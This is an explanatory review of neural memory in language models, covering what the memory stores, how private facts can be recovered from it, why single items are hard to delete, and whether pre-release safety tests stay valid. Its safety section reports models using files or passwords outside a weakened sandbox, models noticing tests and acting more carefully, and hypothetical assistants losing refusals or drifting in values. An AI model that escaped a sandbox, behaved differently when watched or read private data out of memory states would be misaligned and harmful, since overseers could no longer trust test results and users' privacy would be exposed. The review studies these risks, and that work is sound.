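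The gradient ascent result is also less strange than it looks, because LaCT and ViTTT use the dot-product loss behind the additive write rather than the squared error that Titans uses. With this loss, the last layer's update doesn't depend on what the memory already returns. For example, if the memory is one number that starts at 0, the value is 10 and the step size is 0.1, descent adds 1 at each step and ascent subtracts 1. If the slow weights are retrained to produce $-10$ instead of 10, ascent builds exactly the memory that descent built before. A model retrained with ascent may therefore still memorize well, with the signs reversed.

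This doesn't work with the squared error. Descent towards 10 moves the memory to 2, 3.6 and 4.88, in ever smaller steps. Ascent with a value of $-10$ moves it to 2, 4.4, 7.28 and 10.74, and the steps keep growing. Ascent might therefore do harm in Titans, and LaCT can't show whether it would.

The choice of loss also weakens the result on extra steps. In the one-number example, the dot-product loss keeps falling after the memory has passed 10, so a lower loss doesn't mean a more accurate value. LaCT limits this growth by rescaling its weights, but the loss still doesn't measure how far the memory is from the right answer.

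A model that reads its memory with the current token's key instead of a query still gets back the values stored under similar keys. In the example about Ines, it could use the key at the second "level" to retrieve what it stored at the first. Retrieval can also work when queries and keys occupy separate regions on a map. If every query were the exact negative of its matching key, the two groups would lie on opposite sides, but a linear memory would still return the right value with its sign flipped. This argument is weaker for a memory with several layers, because its behaviour far from the keys is harder to predict.

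None of the three tasks measured recall directly. *GradMem* (2026), which proposes a rival memory, tested recall in LaCT and in TTT-Linear, an earlier design with a linear memory. The models had to store key-value pairs and return the exact value for a given key. With few pairs, TTT-Linear was right about 97 per cent of the time and LaCT between 96 and 99.9 per cent. In a harder test with more pairs, TTT-Linear fell to 38.6 per cent and LaCT to 62.5, although the best of three LaCT runs reached 91.6. These designs can evidently store and retrieve pairs when a task requires it, but the experiment doesn't show how much a language model uses this ability on ordinary text.

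The designers of these architectures do not appear to have published a rebuttal. Liu and colleagues thank Tianyuan Zhang, who led the work on LaCT, for experimental details, and Yu Sun, who led the work on TTT-Linear, for reviewing an early version. *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* (2026) comes closest to a reply. It formalizes a symmetry that matters for interpreting the ascent test and distinguishes retraining a model from changing one already trained. *Titan-Llama* continues to treat the updated weights as a memory and lists how retrieval works as an open question.

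Liu and colleagues have shown that the inner loop's stated purpose doesn't reliably describe what it does, so a designer can't assume that a better fit between keys and values makes a better model. But their evidence doesn't rule out that the memory state holds information the model can use, and an auditor who took "not a memory" literally could overlook it.

### Context as a temporary change to the weights

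Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that attention in ordinary transformers can be rewritten as a change of weights, the reverse of treating a weight-changing network as attention.

For the current token, let $a_0$ be the output of the attention step without the context and $a_C$ the output with it. The feedforward step begins by multiplying this vector by a matrix $W$. Now change the matrix by

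$$\Delta W = \frac{W\,(a_C - a_0)\,a_0^\top}{\lVert a_0 \rVert^2}$$

Multiplying the changed matrix by $a_0$ gives $W a_C$. The rest of the network receives the same numbers as it would with the context, so the output is the same.

For example, let $W = (3, 1)$, $a_0 = (1, 0)$ and $a_C = (1, 2)$. The product is 3 without the context and 5 with it. The formula gives $\Delta W = (2, 0)$, and multiplying the changed matrix $(5, 1)$ by $a_0$ also gives 5. Like a single write to fast weights, the change is the outer product of two vectors, so it has rank one. It is the smallest change that produces the right result at this point in the network.

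But this change works for only one token. Suppose another token has $a_0 = (0, 1)$ and $a_C = (1, 1)$. With the context, the product should be 4, but the changed matrix gives 1. This token needs $\Delta W = (0, 3)$ instead. Dherin and colleagues say that no single fixed change is likely to represent a context exactly in general transformers. They also stress that the change is implicit, meaning the computer never calculates it in normal use.

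The basic proof assumes that $a_0$ is not zero and leaves out skip connections, the shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) pointed out that the original analysis covered only the last token and the first block, and that its treatment of skip connections didn't quite match standard transformers. Innocenti and Achour extended the analysis to every token and block, but with skip connections, one of the bias vectors also has to change. Both groups checked their formulas on small transformers trained to solve linear regression problems.

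Current language models often have no such bias vectors. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) changed a scaling vector instead, and proved the equivalence for several modern designs. In tests on Google's Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion weights, the patched model without the prompt produced the same text as the original model with it, given sufficient numerical precision. But the patch describes the effect of a context that the model has already read, because the program had to run the original model with the full context first to find out which activations the patch should reproduce. It also had to compute a new patch for every token.

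Dherin and colleagues also looked for a single patch that works approximately for every query. They fitted it to up to 100 sample queries for a one-layer transformer, again on linear regression. It became more accurate on new queries as the sample grew. With linear attention, part of the patch is the same for every query. That part is the sum of key-value products, which is the fast-weight matrix.

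### Why the formula doesn't settle the matter

Liu and colleagues' theorem covers more than neural memory. The proof requires a linear last layer and gradient steps, and many ordinary language models end in a linear layer. If a developer trained that layer by plain gradient descent, its final matrix would be the starting matrix plus a sum of products from the training data. By the same reasoning, pre-release training would be linear attention over everything the model had read, but the finished layer would still be made of weights.

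The opposite rewriting, which treats context as weight updates, applies just as broadly. Dherin and colleagues show that each additional token of context acts like a gradient step on the feedforward matrix. They concede that this form follows from simple algebra, because any series of additions to a matrix can be written as gradient steps on some loss. The content of the steps, which is each token's effect on the attention output, is more informative.

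Persistence distinguishes a Titans-style memory from an ordinary prompt better than the formulas used to describe them. The memory's fast-weight matrix exists before anyone asks a question and can outlast the text that produced it, while the implicit weight change for an ordinary prompt is a mathematical description that the machine doesn't store. A Titans-style memory therefore shouldn't be exempt from an audit just because it can be described as attention, and the idea that context changes the weights doesn't justify treating every prompt as fine-tuning.

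### What would count as evidence of memory

Whether a model remembers something is a question about its later behaviour, and most experiments on training during use measure something else. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Memory LLM Test-Time Training Should Require Behavioral Evidence Beyond Perplexity*, warn of "evidence migration". A result such as lower perplexity on the next page of a document gradually becomes support for the claim that an assistant can learn about its users. They propose three levels of evidence:

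| Level | Typical evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Stream adaptation | Lower loss on later parts of the same text, or better scores on long documents | The model adapts to what it is reading |
| Bridge | Finding a hidden item, or giving the right answer a higher probability after the text is gone | The model can compress a context into its internal state |
| Deployment memory | Correct answers or actions after the text is gone, despite rewording, delay and later corrections, with unrelated behaviour unchanged | The assistant remembers what a user told it |

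Song and colleagues applied the scale to 24 papers. Ten mainly offered evidence of adaptation to a text or task, and eight, including MemoryLLM, reached the bridge level. The other six were benchmarks for assistant memory, which define the top level but don't show that training during use can reach it. Only one person did the rating, and the team regards eight of the classifications as borderline.

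The bridge rating for MemoryLLM is defensible, but it is a close call. Its developers tested reworded statements, effects on other facts and recall after further updates, but they ran these tests in separate experiments and did not use a user's corrections. Song and colleagues did not rate Titans or ATLAS. By their standard, finding a number in a 16,000-token text would be bridge evidence, because the model answers within the same sequence.

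To show why the levels matter, Song and colleagues taught invented access codes to Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights. For each code, they trained a small adapter for one gradient step on a sentence that stated the code. They then removed the sentence and asked for the code directly, with reworded questions, and after a delay. The loss on the correct answer fell by at least 0.46 on average in all three models, but none produced a correct code in 48 questions of each kind.

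In one example from the smallest model, the update reduced the loss on the correct answer from 5.29 to 4.70, meaning its probability rose from about 0.5 to 0.9 per cent. Other continuations remained far more likely, and the model answered "1234567890". A simple program that stored the sentences as text, searched them by keyword and put the result in the prompt led to the right answer all 48 times, but under easy conditions. When Song and colleagues reworded the stored sentences and added misleading ones, the top search result was wrong every time.

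More training did produce recall, but it also disrupted the model's behaviour on unrelated questions. The table shows the results for the smallest model, and its last column gives the share of 144 unrelated questions on which the model still behaved as it should.

| Gradient steps per fact | Direct question (%) | Reworded question (%) | Unrelated behaviour preserved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 97.9 |
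| 4 | 0 | 0 | 93.8 |
| 16 | 72.9 | 54.2 | 9.7 |

These were ordinary models with adapters, and no outer loop had prepared them for such updates. Titans and MemoryLLM did have that preparation, so the failure after one step is weak evidence about them. Song and colleagues intended the experiment only as a counterexample to the idea that a lower loss implies recall, and it is enough for that. The 16-step result also matters for the audit claim, because a developer who checked only whether the model had learned the codes would have called the update a success, even though it had disturbed the answers to nine out of ten unrelated questions.

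## Can anyone read what such a memory contains?

Researchers have recovered private facts from the fast weights of released models without seeing the text those facts came from. They have been less successful at predicting how one part of a memory will affect the model's answers, and least successful at removing one item without losing the rest. Someone who has the memory state but not the text about Ines may need to find out whether the state contains the parking level, predict whether it will affect other answers, and delete only that fact.

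### Asking the model

The simplest way to read a memory is to ask the model a question. In *Titan-Llama*, a version with no memory and only short attention windows in its first four layers found none of the items hidden in texts of 8,000 tokens. A version with the memory modules found 96 per cent of single items, and 90.5 per cent when it had to answer several queries about the same text. At 32,000 tokens, twice the training length, these scores fell to 78.7 and 34.5 per cent.

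A wrong answer doesn't prove that a fact is missing. In *Facts as First Class Objects*, a very small Titans model usually failed to complete its facts when prompted, but it picked the right answer 45 to 85 per cent of the time in a multiple-choice test. Testers can also find only the facts they think to ask about.

### Recovering text from the numbers

An ordinary key-value cache is fairly easy to read because it has a separate entry for each token. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) explains that anyone with the cache and the slow weights of an older transformer can in theory recover the input by inverting the matrices that produced the keys and values. Many newer models share keys and values among several attention heads, which prevents this inversion but not every other attack. In a matrix of fast weights, each number mixes contributions from many tokens, so no token has its own entry to look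 up.

Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, trained a decoder to undo this mixing in Mamba, a predecessor of Mamba-2 that also keeps a memory of fixed size. One copy of the model read a text, and a second copy learned to reconstruct it from the first copy's final state alone. They scored the overlap between the two texts out of 100. For a model with 130 million weights, the score was 98.6 for texts of 4 tokens, 85.0 for 128 tokens and 66.6 for 256.

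Larger models did better, but numbers were the hardest to recover at every size. In news texts of 256 tokens, the decoder left out 50.8 per cent of numbers with the smallest model and 22.7 per cent with a model of 1.4 billion weights. In one example, it turned "42" into "57". The decoder is a language model, so it can invent a plausible detail where the state lacks the real one. A reader who had only the reconstruction couldn't tell which details were invented.

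In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much an outsider could learn from a tiny part of a memory. They wrote conversations for hundreds of invented people. Each conversation gave Qwen3.5-2B a private "condition", a secret "vault word", and rules for answering the commands PING, STATUS and VERIFY, with four possibilities for each. The model's Gated DeltaNet layers hold 4.7 million fast weights. Fu and colleagues took 8,192 of them, or 0.174 per cent, and reduced each to a whole number from 0 to 8. They trained linear classifiers on 384 people and tested them on 128 others. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions in two separate runs.

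| Predicted item | First run | Second run | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private condition | 83.6 | 89.1 | 25 |
| Vault word | 43.0 | 33.6 | 25 |
| Rule for PING | 50.0 | 47.7 | 25 |
| Rule for STATUS | 43.0 | 43.8 | 25 |
| Rule for VERIFY | 35.2 | 40.6 | 25 |
| Condition and vault word together | 36.7 | 29.7 | 6.25 |

Some of this information remained after 24 further turns about public topics. A classifier trained on the earlier states identified the condition in 42.2 per cent of cases, but predicted that same condition in only 21.1 per cent of matched conversations that contained a different one. In another experiment, the model read comments by 300 invented authors, which did not necessarily mention the author's age. A predictor estimated each author's age from the same share of the fast weights with an average error of 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median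 age.

These classifiers choose from a short list of answers and need hundreds of labelled examples for each question. An auditor could use them to find out which of four levels Ines parked on, but not to discover that the memory contains something about a car if nobody already suspected it.

The classifiers also miss a lot. In a further run, they predicted the STATUS rule correctly for 47 of 128 people, while the model followed the rule for 123. Part of the gap arises because the classifiers received few of the fast weights, and part because the model could also use its key-value cache.

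### A dictionary for single writes

Finding a fact in memory doesn't show how it affects the model's behaviour. To test this, Fu and colleagues paired conversations that differed only in their private content, including the VERIFY rule. Before the command arrived, they replaced the fast weights of one conversation with those of the other and left the key-value cache unchanged. In all 384 pairs, the model's preference shifted towards the answer that matched the imported memory. On average, the odds of that answer against the original one rose about sixfold. The memory as a whole therefore influences the model's decisions, but the swap doesn't show which part is responsible.

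WriteSAE, the method that Young developed for Gated DeltaNet layers, works on one write at a time. It is a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a dictionary of patterns and describes each input as a sum of a few of them. Interpretability researchers usually apply such dictionaries to activations, which are vectors. A Gated DeltaNet write is the outer product of a value and a key, so Young gave each dictionary pattern the same form:

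$$S \approx \bar{S} + \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{active}} a_i\, v_i w_i^\top$$

Here $\bar{S}$ is the average memory state, $v_i w_i^\top$ is a pattern and $a_i$ is its strength. A pattern needs $128 + 128 = 256$ numbers, while an unrestricted $128 \times 128$ matrix needs 16,384. Young trained each dictionary on the memory states that Qwen3.5-0.8B produced while reading 5,000 web passages. Each dictionary has 2,048 patterns, of which about 32 are active at a time.

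A dictionary can rebuild a memory state accurately without capturing anything the model uses, so Young also ran a replacement test:

1. At a position where the dictionary finds an active pattern, the program removes the model's own write.
2. It inserts the strongest active pattern in place of that write.
3. It continues the forward pass and measures how far the probabilities of the next token have moved from the original ones.

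The program repeats the test with the write deleted, and again with a random pattern of the same strength. Across 4,851 positions in three layers, the learned pattern disturbed the output less than deletion did in 92.4 per cent of cases. In layer 9, the median disturbance was 0.40 with the learned pattern, 1.09 with deletion and 2.02 with a random pattern, on a scale where zero means no change.

Doing better than deletion is a low standard. For a typical pattern in layer 9, the replacement still changed the model's first choice of next token about 40 per cent of the time, while deletion changed it 63 to 70 per cent of the time. In layers 1 and 17, the learned pattern reduced the median disturbance by less than a third.

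The patterns also reveal less about the content than the word "dictionary" suggests. One is active on pieces of newly introduced names, another on punctuation next to list numbers, and a third in factual passages. An auditor could learn from them that the model stored a name, but probably not that the name was Ines.

### Predicting the effect on the output

Young also derived a formula for how a small extra pattern in the memory changes the score of a possible next token. Each later update multiplies the pattern by a forget gate $\alpha$. If later keys don't overlap with $w$, nothing else happens to it. A later query $q$ then reads the pattern in proportion to $w \cdot q$, and the result favours a token in proportion to the match between $v$ and that token's output vector $u$:

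$$\Delta \text{score} \approx G\,(w \cdot q)\,(v \cdot u), \qquad G = \alpha_1 \alpha_2 \cdots \alpha_n$$

If the gate is 0.9 for ten tokens, $G$ is about 0.35. With $w \cdot q = 2$ and $v \cdot u = 3$, the token's score rises by about 2.1. After 50 tokens, $G$ would be about 0.005 and the score would barely rise.

For the eight patterns that Young highlights, the formula reaches a median $R^2$ of 0.98, so it typically accounts for about 98 per cent of the variation in the measured changes. Young states in the main text that this required no fitted parameters. But according to the appendix, $G$ also has to account for everything that later layers do to the signal, and Young obtained it by fitting a separate number to the measurements for each combination of prompt, pattern and token. The result therefore shows that the effects have the expected form, but not that anyone could have predicted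 their size beforehand.

A separate experiment is closer to what an auditor would need. Young used the formula to choose a direction that should make a given token more likely, wrote it into the memory at one position, and compared the predicted effect with the actual one. The effect had the predicted sign in 84.6 per cent of 2,000 trials. The formula was poor at predicting the effect's size. The correlation was 0.16, and the $R^2$ of $-0.06$ means that predicting the average change every time would have been slightly more accurate.

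Stronger edits can still steer the model. Young wrote such a direction at three positions in a row, at three times the strength of a normal write. Tokens that the model had ranked between 100th and 1,000th then appeared in every continuation, up from a third before. Tokens that started far lower never appeared, and doubling that strength made the edit less effective.

### Where the dictionary stops working

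Most of these results come from one of the 16 memories in one layer of Qwen3.5-0.8B, although the replacement test gave similar results for the other memories in that layer. Only 316 of the 2,048 patterns were in use on new text. When Young retrained the dictionary from a different random start, fewer than 1 per cent of the individual patterns matched, though the number of patterns of each broad type stayed similar. So two auditors who each trained their own dictionary would describe the same memory in different terms.

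The results for other models are mixed. In the table, alignment measures how closely the better-matching patterns point in the same direction as the model's own writes, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The last column gives the percentage of positions where the pattern did better than deletion; chance would be 50. RWKV-7 is another design with a fixed-size memory.

| Model | Alignment | Better than deletion (%) |
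|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion weights, layer 9 | 0.262 | 91.2 |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 0.152 | 48 |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 0.085 | No separate result |
| DeltaNet, 1.3 billion | 0.997 | 48.3 |
| RWKV-7, 1.5 billion | 0.180 | 45.3 |
| Mamba-2, 370 million | 0.058 | 88.1 |

Alignment falls as Qwen3.5 gets larger, but it is a poor guide to whether the patterns work. DeltaNet has almost perfect alignment but a chance-level result, while Mamba-2 gets a good result with hardly any alignment. Young explains that DeltaNet has no forget gate, so accumulated history dominates its memory state rather than the latest write.

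The chance-level result for the 4-billion-parameter model is the most serious limit, because models in wide use are usually larger than that. The dictionary for this model rebuilt memory states more accurately than the one for the small model, so poor training doesn't explain the result. Young suggests that a larger model needs a dictionary trained to match the writes themselves. The claim in an appendix that patterns beat deletion more than 89 per cent of the time across all sizes of Qwen3.5 contradicts the measured 48 per cent.

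The special form of the patterns may not matter much either. At the main test location, a conventional dictionary did just as well once Young reduced each of its reconstructions to a single outer product.

### Removing one item

The two-number memory from the fast-weight example shows why deletion is difficult. After the delta rule has stored 2 at key A and 1 at key B, the memory is $(1.88, -0.16)$. An operator who wants to erase the item at key A could write the value 0 there:

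$$m = (1.88, -0.16) - 1.88 \cdot (1, 0) = (0, -0.16)$$

Key A now returns 0, but key B returns $-0.13$ instead of 1, so the operator has also destroyed the item stored at key B. Zero was also the wrong target for key A. If the program had never stored anything there, the memory would be $(0.6, 0.8)$, and key A would return 0.6 because it overlaps with key B.

To get to that state, the operator has to work out what remained of the first write after the second. The first write was $(2, 0)$. The write at key B removed the part that lay along key B, which left $(1.28, -0.96)$. Subtracting this from the memory gives exactly $(0.6, 0.8)$. The calculation requires the key and write strength of every later token. In a real model these aren't enough, because the item also influenced the activations from which later layers computed their keys and values. The operator would have to run the text again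 without the item.

Gated DeltaNet's forgetting doesn't solve the problem. *Erase-then-Delta Attention* (2026) points out that the same key determines where the model corrects old content and where it writes new content. The forget gate can weaken the whole memory, but the model can't clear an outdated item stored under one key while it writes under another. The proposed design separates the two addresses, which could help the model discard old material, but it wouldn't tell an operator which address holds the fact about Ines.

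Tests on real models show that a deletion can appear successful and still leave traces of the record. *Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention* (2026) compares masking, where the program marks a record for the model to ignore, with a run in which the model never received the record. In one example, both gave the same answer, but masking left a residue in the fast weights. According to Fu and colleagues' summary of the work, masking removes the exact answer, but someone who already suspects what it was can still confirm it by including it in a question.

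In another example, setting all the fast weights to zero didn't remove an invented patient's ward code. The model still gave the code's first token a probability of 88 per cent, because its other stores, including the attention cache, were unchanged. Anyone deleting an item from a hybrid model has to remove it from every store.

Young removed a single pattern at 150 positions where it was active. The probability of the token that the pattern favoured most fell by about 11 per cent, and adding the pattern elsewhere had no clear effect. But the model had typically ranked this token around 68,000th, so the drop hardly mattered. Deleting a whole fact would probably require removing several patterns together, which remains an open problem.

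### Memories without a dictionary

WriteSAE covers Gated DeltaNet, but no published study appears to have done the same work for a multi-layer Titans-style memory or a MemoryLLM pool. One obstacle for Titans is the lack of public code, which led Di Nepi and colleagues to rebuild the model.

The other obstacle is mathematical. If a matrix memory's keys have 128 numbers each, its outputs for 128 linearly independent keys fully determine it, but no such short list of outputs determines a network with a non-linear step. A gradient step also changes all the network's layers at once. The change to the last layer is still a sum of outer products, so a dictionary like WriteSAE could describe it, but it can have different effects depending on what the earlier layers do to the query.

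It is also unclear what the output of such a memory should mean. *Titan-Llama* first trained the memory to reproduce what attention would have returned for the older text, but this worked poorly. In the final version, the memory can return anything that helps the rest of the model predict the next token. Liu and colleagues found that a closer fit between keys and values can make results worse, so an auditor can't assume that the output is the stored value.

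A MemoryLLM pool may be easier to study, because its vectors have the same number of dimensions as ordinary activations, so existing dictionaries could be applied to them. It is uncertain whether the dictionaries' patterns would mean the same thing in the pool, since the model packs up to 512 tokens into 256 vectors.

Some methods describe a change in weights in plain words, without dictionaries. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, fine-tuned many copies of a model in known ways and used them to train an adapter. When they attached the adapter to another fine-tuned copy, that copy could describe how its weights had changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. Adding the difference to the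 model's activations made it write text that resembled the fine-tuning data.

Both methods were developed for fine-tuned weights, and no published test seems to have applied them to a memory written during use. They might work well there. The approach by Goel and colleagues needs many weight changes with known causes, and an operator can produce as many as needed by giving the model texts to read. But a description could still be wrong, and an operator who no longer had the original text would have little to check it against.

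### White-box access and its limits

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope make the optimistic case in their essay *AI is easy to control* (2023). They call neural networks white boxes because developers can easily read and change every number inside them, which nobody can do with a human brain. Gradient descent can use this access to change behaviour even when no person understands the numbers.

The argument applies well to neural memory. A developer can compute how each number in the memory affects a given answer. In the two-number memory, for example, raising the first number by 0.1 raises the reading at key A by 0.1 and the reading at key B by 0.06. A developer can also edit the numbers, move them to another conversation, or compare them with the known starting state.

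The usual reply is that a developer can have access to the numbers without understanding them. A gradient measures how a small change to the memory would affect one chosen output for one chosen prompt. If a stored instruction takes effect only when a user mentions a particular company, the developer has to think of that company before a gradient can reveal the instruction.

The effect of a small change also doesn't always predict the effect of a large one. One of Young's patterns did better than deletion about 93 per cent of the time at its natural strength, but when he scaled it up to the size of a normal write, it disturbed the output 13 times as much as deletion.

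The optimists can answer that an operator doesn't always need to understand a memory to control it. An operator who distrusts a memory state can reset it to its starting state, which removes everything it has absorbed from what the model read. Doing the same to the slow weights would erase the whole model. But resetting the memory also deletes everything the user wanted the model to remember, and the operator first needs a reason to distrust the state.

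### Compared with slow weights

A memory state is usually much smaller than the slow weights. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, 4.7 million fast weights held traces of conversations about 950 tokens long, while the same model's roughly 2 billion slow weights reflect all of its training data. Someone trying to read a memory therefore has fewer numbers to examine and far fewer possible contents to consider.

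Slow weights stay the same during use, so once researchers have found how a model refuses dangerous requests, the finding applies to every copy of that version. A memory state differs for every user and changes with every token, so a description of it could be out of date by the next token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that current interpretability methods describe a static system, and that there are no mature methods for following internal structures while a model learns.

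A tool for reading memories doesn't have to be rebuilt for every user. Fu and colleagues' classifiers worked on people they hadn't been trained on, and Young's dictionary worked on new text. This works because the slow weights that produce keys and values are the same for everyone. In Hope, the networks that produce keys and values change during use, so a tool trained on one user's memory might fail on another's. Even with fixed slow weights, the classifier for private conditions became less accurate as the conversation went on. Nobody has tested such tools on a memory that an operator has kept for months.

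The opacity claim is too strong for the fast weights of small Gated DeltaNet models. An auditor with a specific question, a short list of possible answers and enough labelled examples can often learn something from the memory state alone. This is also a privacy risk, because anyone else who obtains the state can use the same method. There is little evidence that outsiders can read fast weights any better than slow weights when the question is open-ended, the model is larger or the memory has multiple layers.

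## Do safety tests before release still hold once the memory has changed?

Pre-release safety results hold for the memory states the testers tried, and probably for similar ones. If the operator resets the memory after each text, testers can recreate any user's memory state by entering the same text. If the memory builds up over months of one person's conversations, testers can't recreate it before release because those conversations haven't happened yet.

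### What testers examine today

AI companies describe their pre-release tests in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5.5 covers these areas, among others:

- Dangerous capabilities: Testers measured whether the model could help people make chemical or biological weapons, and how close it came to replacing AI researchers. Anthropic treats it as able to help with known types of weapon but not with novel ones.
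- Hacking: The model matched or beat two earlier Anthropic models on every cyber test in the card.
- Harmful requests: Testers sent single messages and also held longer conversations. Compared with its predecessor, the model did better in conversations about biological weapons and worse in those about surveillance.
- Work as an agent: The model wrote code and operated a computer while testers gave it malicious tasks or planted instructions in the material it read. It refused malicious tasks less often than any other model in the comparison.

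OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers similar topics and also has sections on users under 18, health questions, and whether the models obey restrictions, heed warnings and avoid deceiving users.

According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute and two other organizations tested the model before its release, and Anthropic also drew on interpretability research, which looks inside the model. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment that is meant to be closed off. Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5. A test result for one version is a poor guide to the next, so developers repeat the tests after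 every retraining.

Even with frozen weights, testers don't always examine the version the public gets. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the testing organization METR worked with an early version of the model, which was better at AI research than the released one.

### A sample of memory states

Before release, testers can examine the slow weights, the update rule and the starting state, but they can only sample the later memory states. To do this, they can let the model read a long text, save the resulting memory as a file, and load that file before each test question, so the model reads each text only once. With 100 saved memories and 2,000 questions, a full test takes 200,000 runs, which is expensive but possible if a program does the grading.

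A clean result from such a sample still leaves room for failures. Suppose that 1 in 100 users' histories would put the memory into a state in which the model answers a dangerous question. The chance that testers miss this in 300 randomly chosen histories is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

If testers find no failures, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of histories cause one. Among a million users, nearly 10,000 could still have a history that causes a failure.

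The calculation also assumes that testers draw the histories at random from real use. A company with an existing chat service could replay old conversations if its users had agreed. But those users were reacting to another model's replies. The new model would have replied differently, so the users' next messages would have been different too.

Neural memory gives testers a second thing to sample besides prompts, and months of conversation are much harder to imitate than a single prompt.

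### The case that test results expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates the problem with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot, whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, testers find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, is of limited help in exploiting known security holes, and writes secure code by default. Three things could then go wrong over the next six months:

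- CodeBot learns how to exploit security holes from researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons.
- Users who object to a refusal often turn out to have a good reason. If CodeBot learns to do what satisfies users, it may refuse less and less, even though nobody has attacked it.
- CodeBot learns to recognize the formal style of test questions and is more careful when it answers them.

The essay concludes that the test report becomes less reliable over time, since each conversation can move the model a little further from the version that was tested. Repeating the tests during use wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a model that learns from every conversation could also learn from the tests.

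CodeBot changes its general weights, so not all of this applies to a model that keeps its slow weights frozen and updates only a memory. Such a memory could certainly collect facts about security holes. It is less clear whether it could also make the model more skilled, because updating only the memory hardly changed general performance in the small experiment by Di Nepi and colleagues.

Whether a model loses its refusals depends on what it learns from. CodeBot learns from user approval, while a Titans-style memory learns to return values for keys, so its update rule doesn't reward pleasing anyone. The memory might still store a user's claim to be a security professional, and the model might then refuse that user less often, but a line in a notes file could have the same effect.

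Neural memory could make it easier for a model to detect that it is being tested. A tester's copy normally starts with an empty memory, while a regular user's copy contains months of material, so an empty memory could reveal the test. Frozen models already have this problem to some degree. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and its sister model voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

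The Oxford essay, published in January 2026, warns only about learning that changes weights, and it acknowledges that no leading model learned this way on a large scale at the time.

### Losing the last move

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a related argument. Safety work today has what the post calls the last-mover advantage. Developers finish shaping a model's behaviour, test it and freeze the weights, so no later training can undo their work. If a model keeps learning after release, its last training comes from its users' conversations instead.

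The post describes three ways a model's goals or values could change as a result. First, learning on the job is like another phase of training, but the developer no longer selects the material. The post compares this with people who may become less honest about how they spend their time when their employers reward billable hours. This comparison fits agents that learn from rewards for completed work better than it fits Titans, whose memory receives no such rewards.

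Second, a model may notice that its goals conflict, for example when being helpful would cause harm, and rank one above the other. In an ordinary chat, that conclusion disappears when the conversation ends. With a lasting memory, the model could keep it and apply it in later conversations. If the memory is neural, the model would have to recall an abstract conclusion and act on it after a long delay. The evidence for lasting recall is weak even for simple facts, as tests of MemoryLLM and M+ on stored passages showed.

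Third, if many copies of a model share a memory, as a MemoryLLM pool would allow, values that arise in one conversation can spread to the other copies.

The post also explains why such changes would be hard to test for. Automated tools can now put a model through thousands of scenarios, but each scenario usually starts with no history. Developers could write an artificial memory as large as a real one, but it would probably lack the chains of cause and effect that form over months, in which the model gives advice, the user acts on it, and the outcome shapes the next request. They could instead test copies at regular intervals after release, which would be expensive, or test without a realistic memory and hope that the results carry over. The post expresses cautious optimism about this last option for memories that consist of text or can't change the model much.

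A model's values can also appear to change when its concepts do. Samuel Knoche's *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* discusses Titans and Hope as early examples of learning in weights. Knoche argues that a model may stop refusing a request if it learns to classify that request differently. For example, it might still refuse to help with "deception" but no longer count a misleading advertisement as deception. A test that checked only whether the model opposes deception would not detect the change.

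### The case that memory is only better context

The opposing argument begins with how a memory state comes about. If $U$ is the update rule, $M_0$ the starting state and $x_1, \dots, x_T$ the texts that the model has read, then

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad \text{answer} = f(\text{prompt}, M_T)$$

For Titans, $M$ includes the carried-over surprise. Both $U$ and $f$ are fixed before release, so the answer depends only on the texts and the prompt, apart from randomness in choosing tokens. The same is true of an ordinary transformer with all those texts in its context. On this view, users have the same model that testers examined, only with a longer input.

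A test result doesn't stay valid just because the memory is computed from inputs. CodeBot's weights after six months are also computed, by a fixed training procedure, from its starting weights and everything its users typed. If that were enough to keep a test result valid, retraining on user data would never require a new test.

A better argument is that very long contexts already create conditions that testers haven't tried. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, from November 2025, describes a coding model that can work through millions of tokens in one task by repeatedly compressing its context. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports on a paper in which Anthropic argues that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how models behave in real situations. The company wants tests that follow a conversation as it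 develops. Even without neural memory, a model may refuse a request at first and then comply after the user has gradually changed the context.

The size and reach of the memory also matter. According to the LessWrong post, the risks are much more severe when updates are unbounded, meaning the model can drift arbitrarily far from the version testers examined. In Gated DeltaNet, Titans and MemoryLLM, the memory has a fixed size, the slow weights don't change, and the operator can restore the starting state at any time. A reader commenting on Knoche's essay sees Titans and Hope more as architectures for processing long sequences than as continual learning in the traditional sense. Someone who accepts this would test them like any other long-context model.

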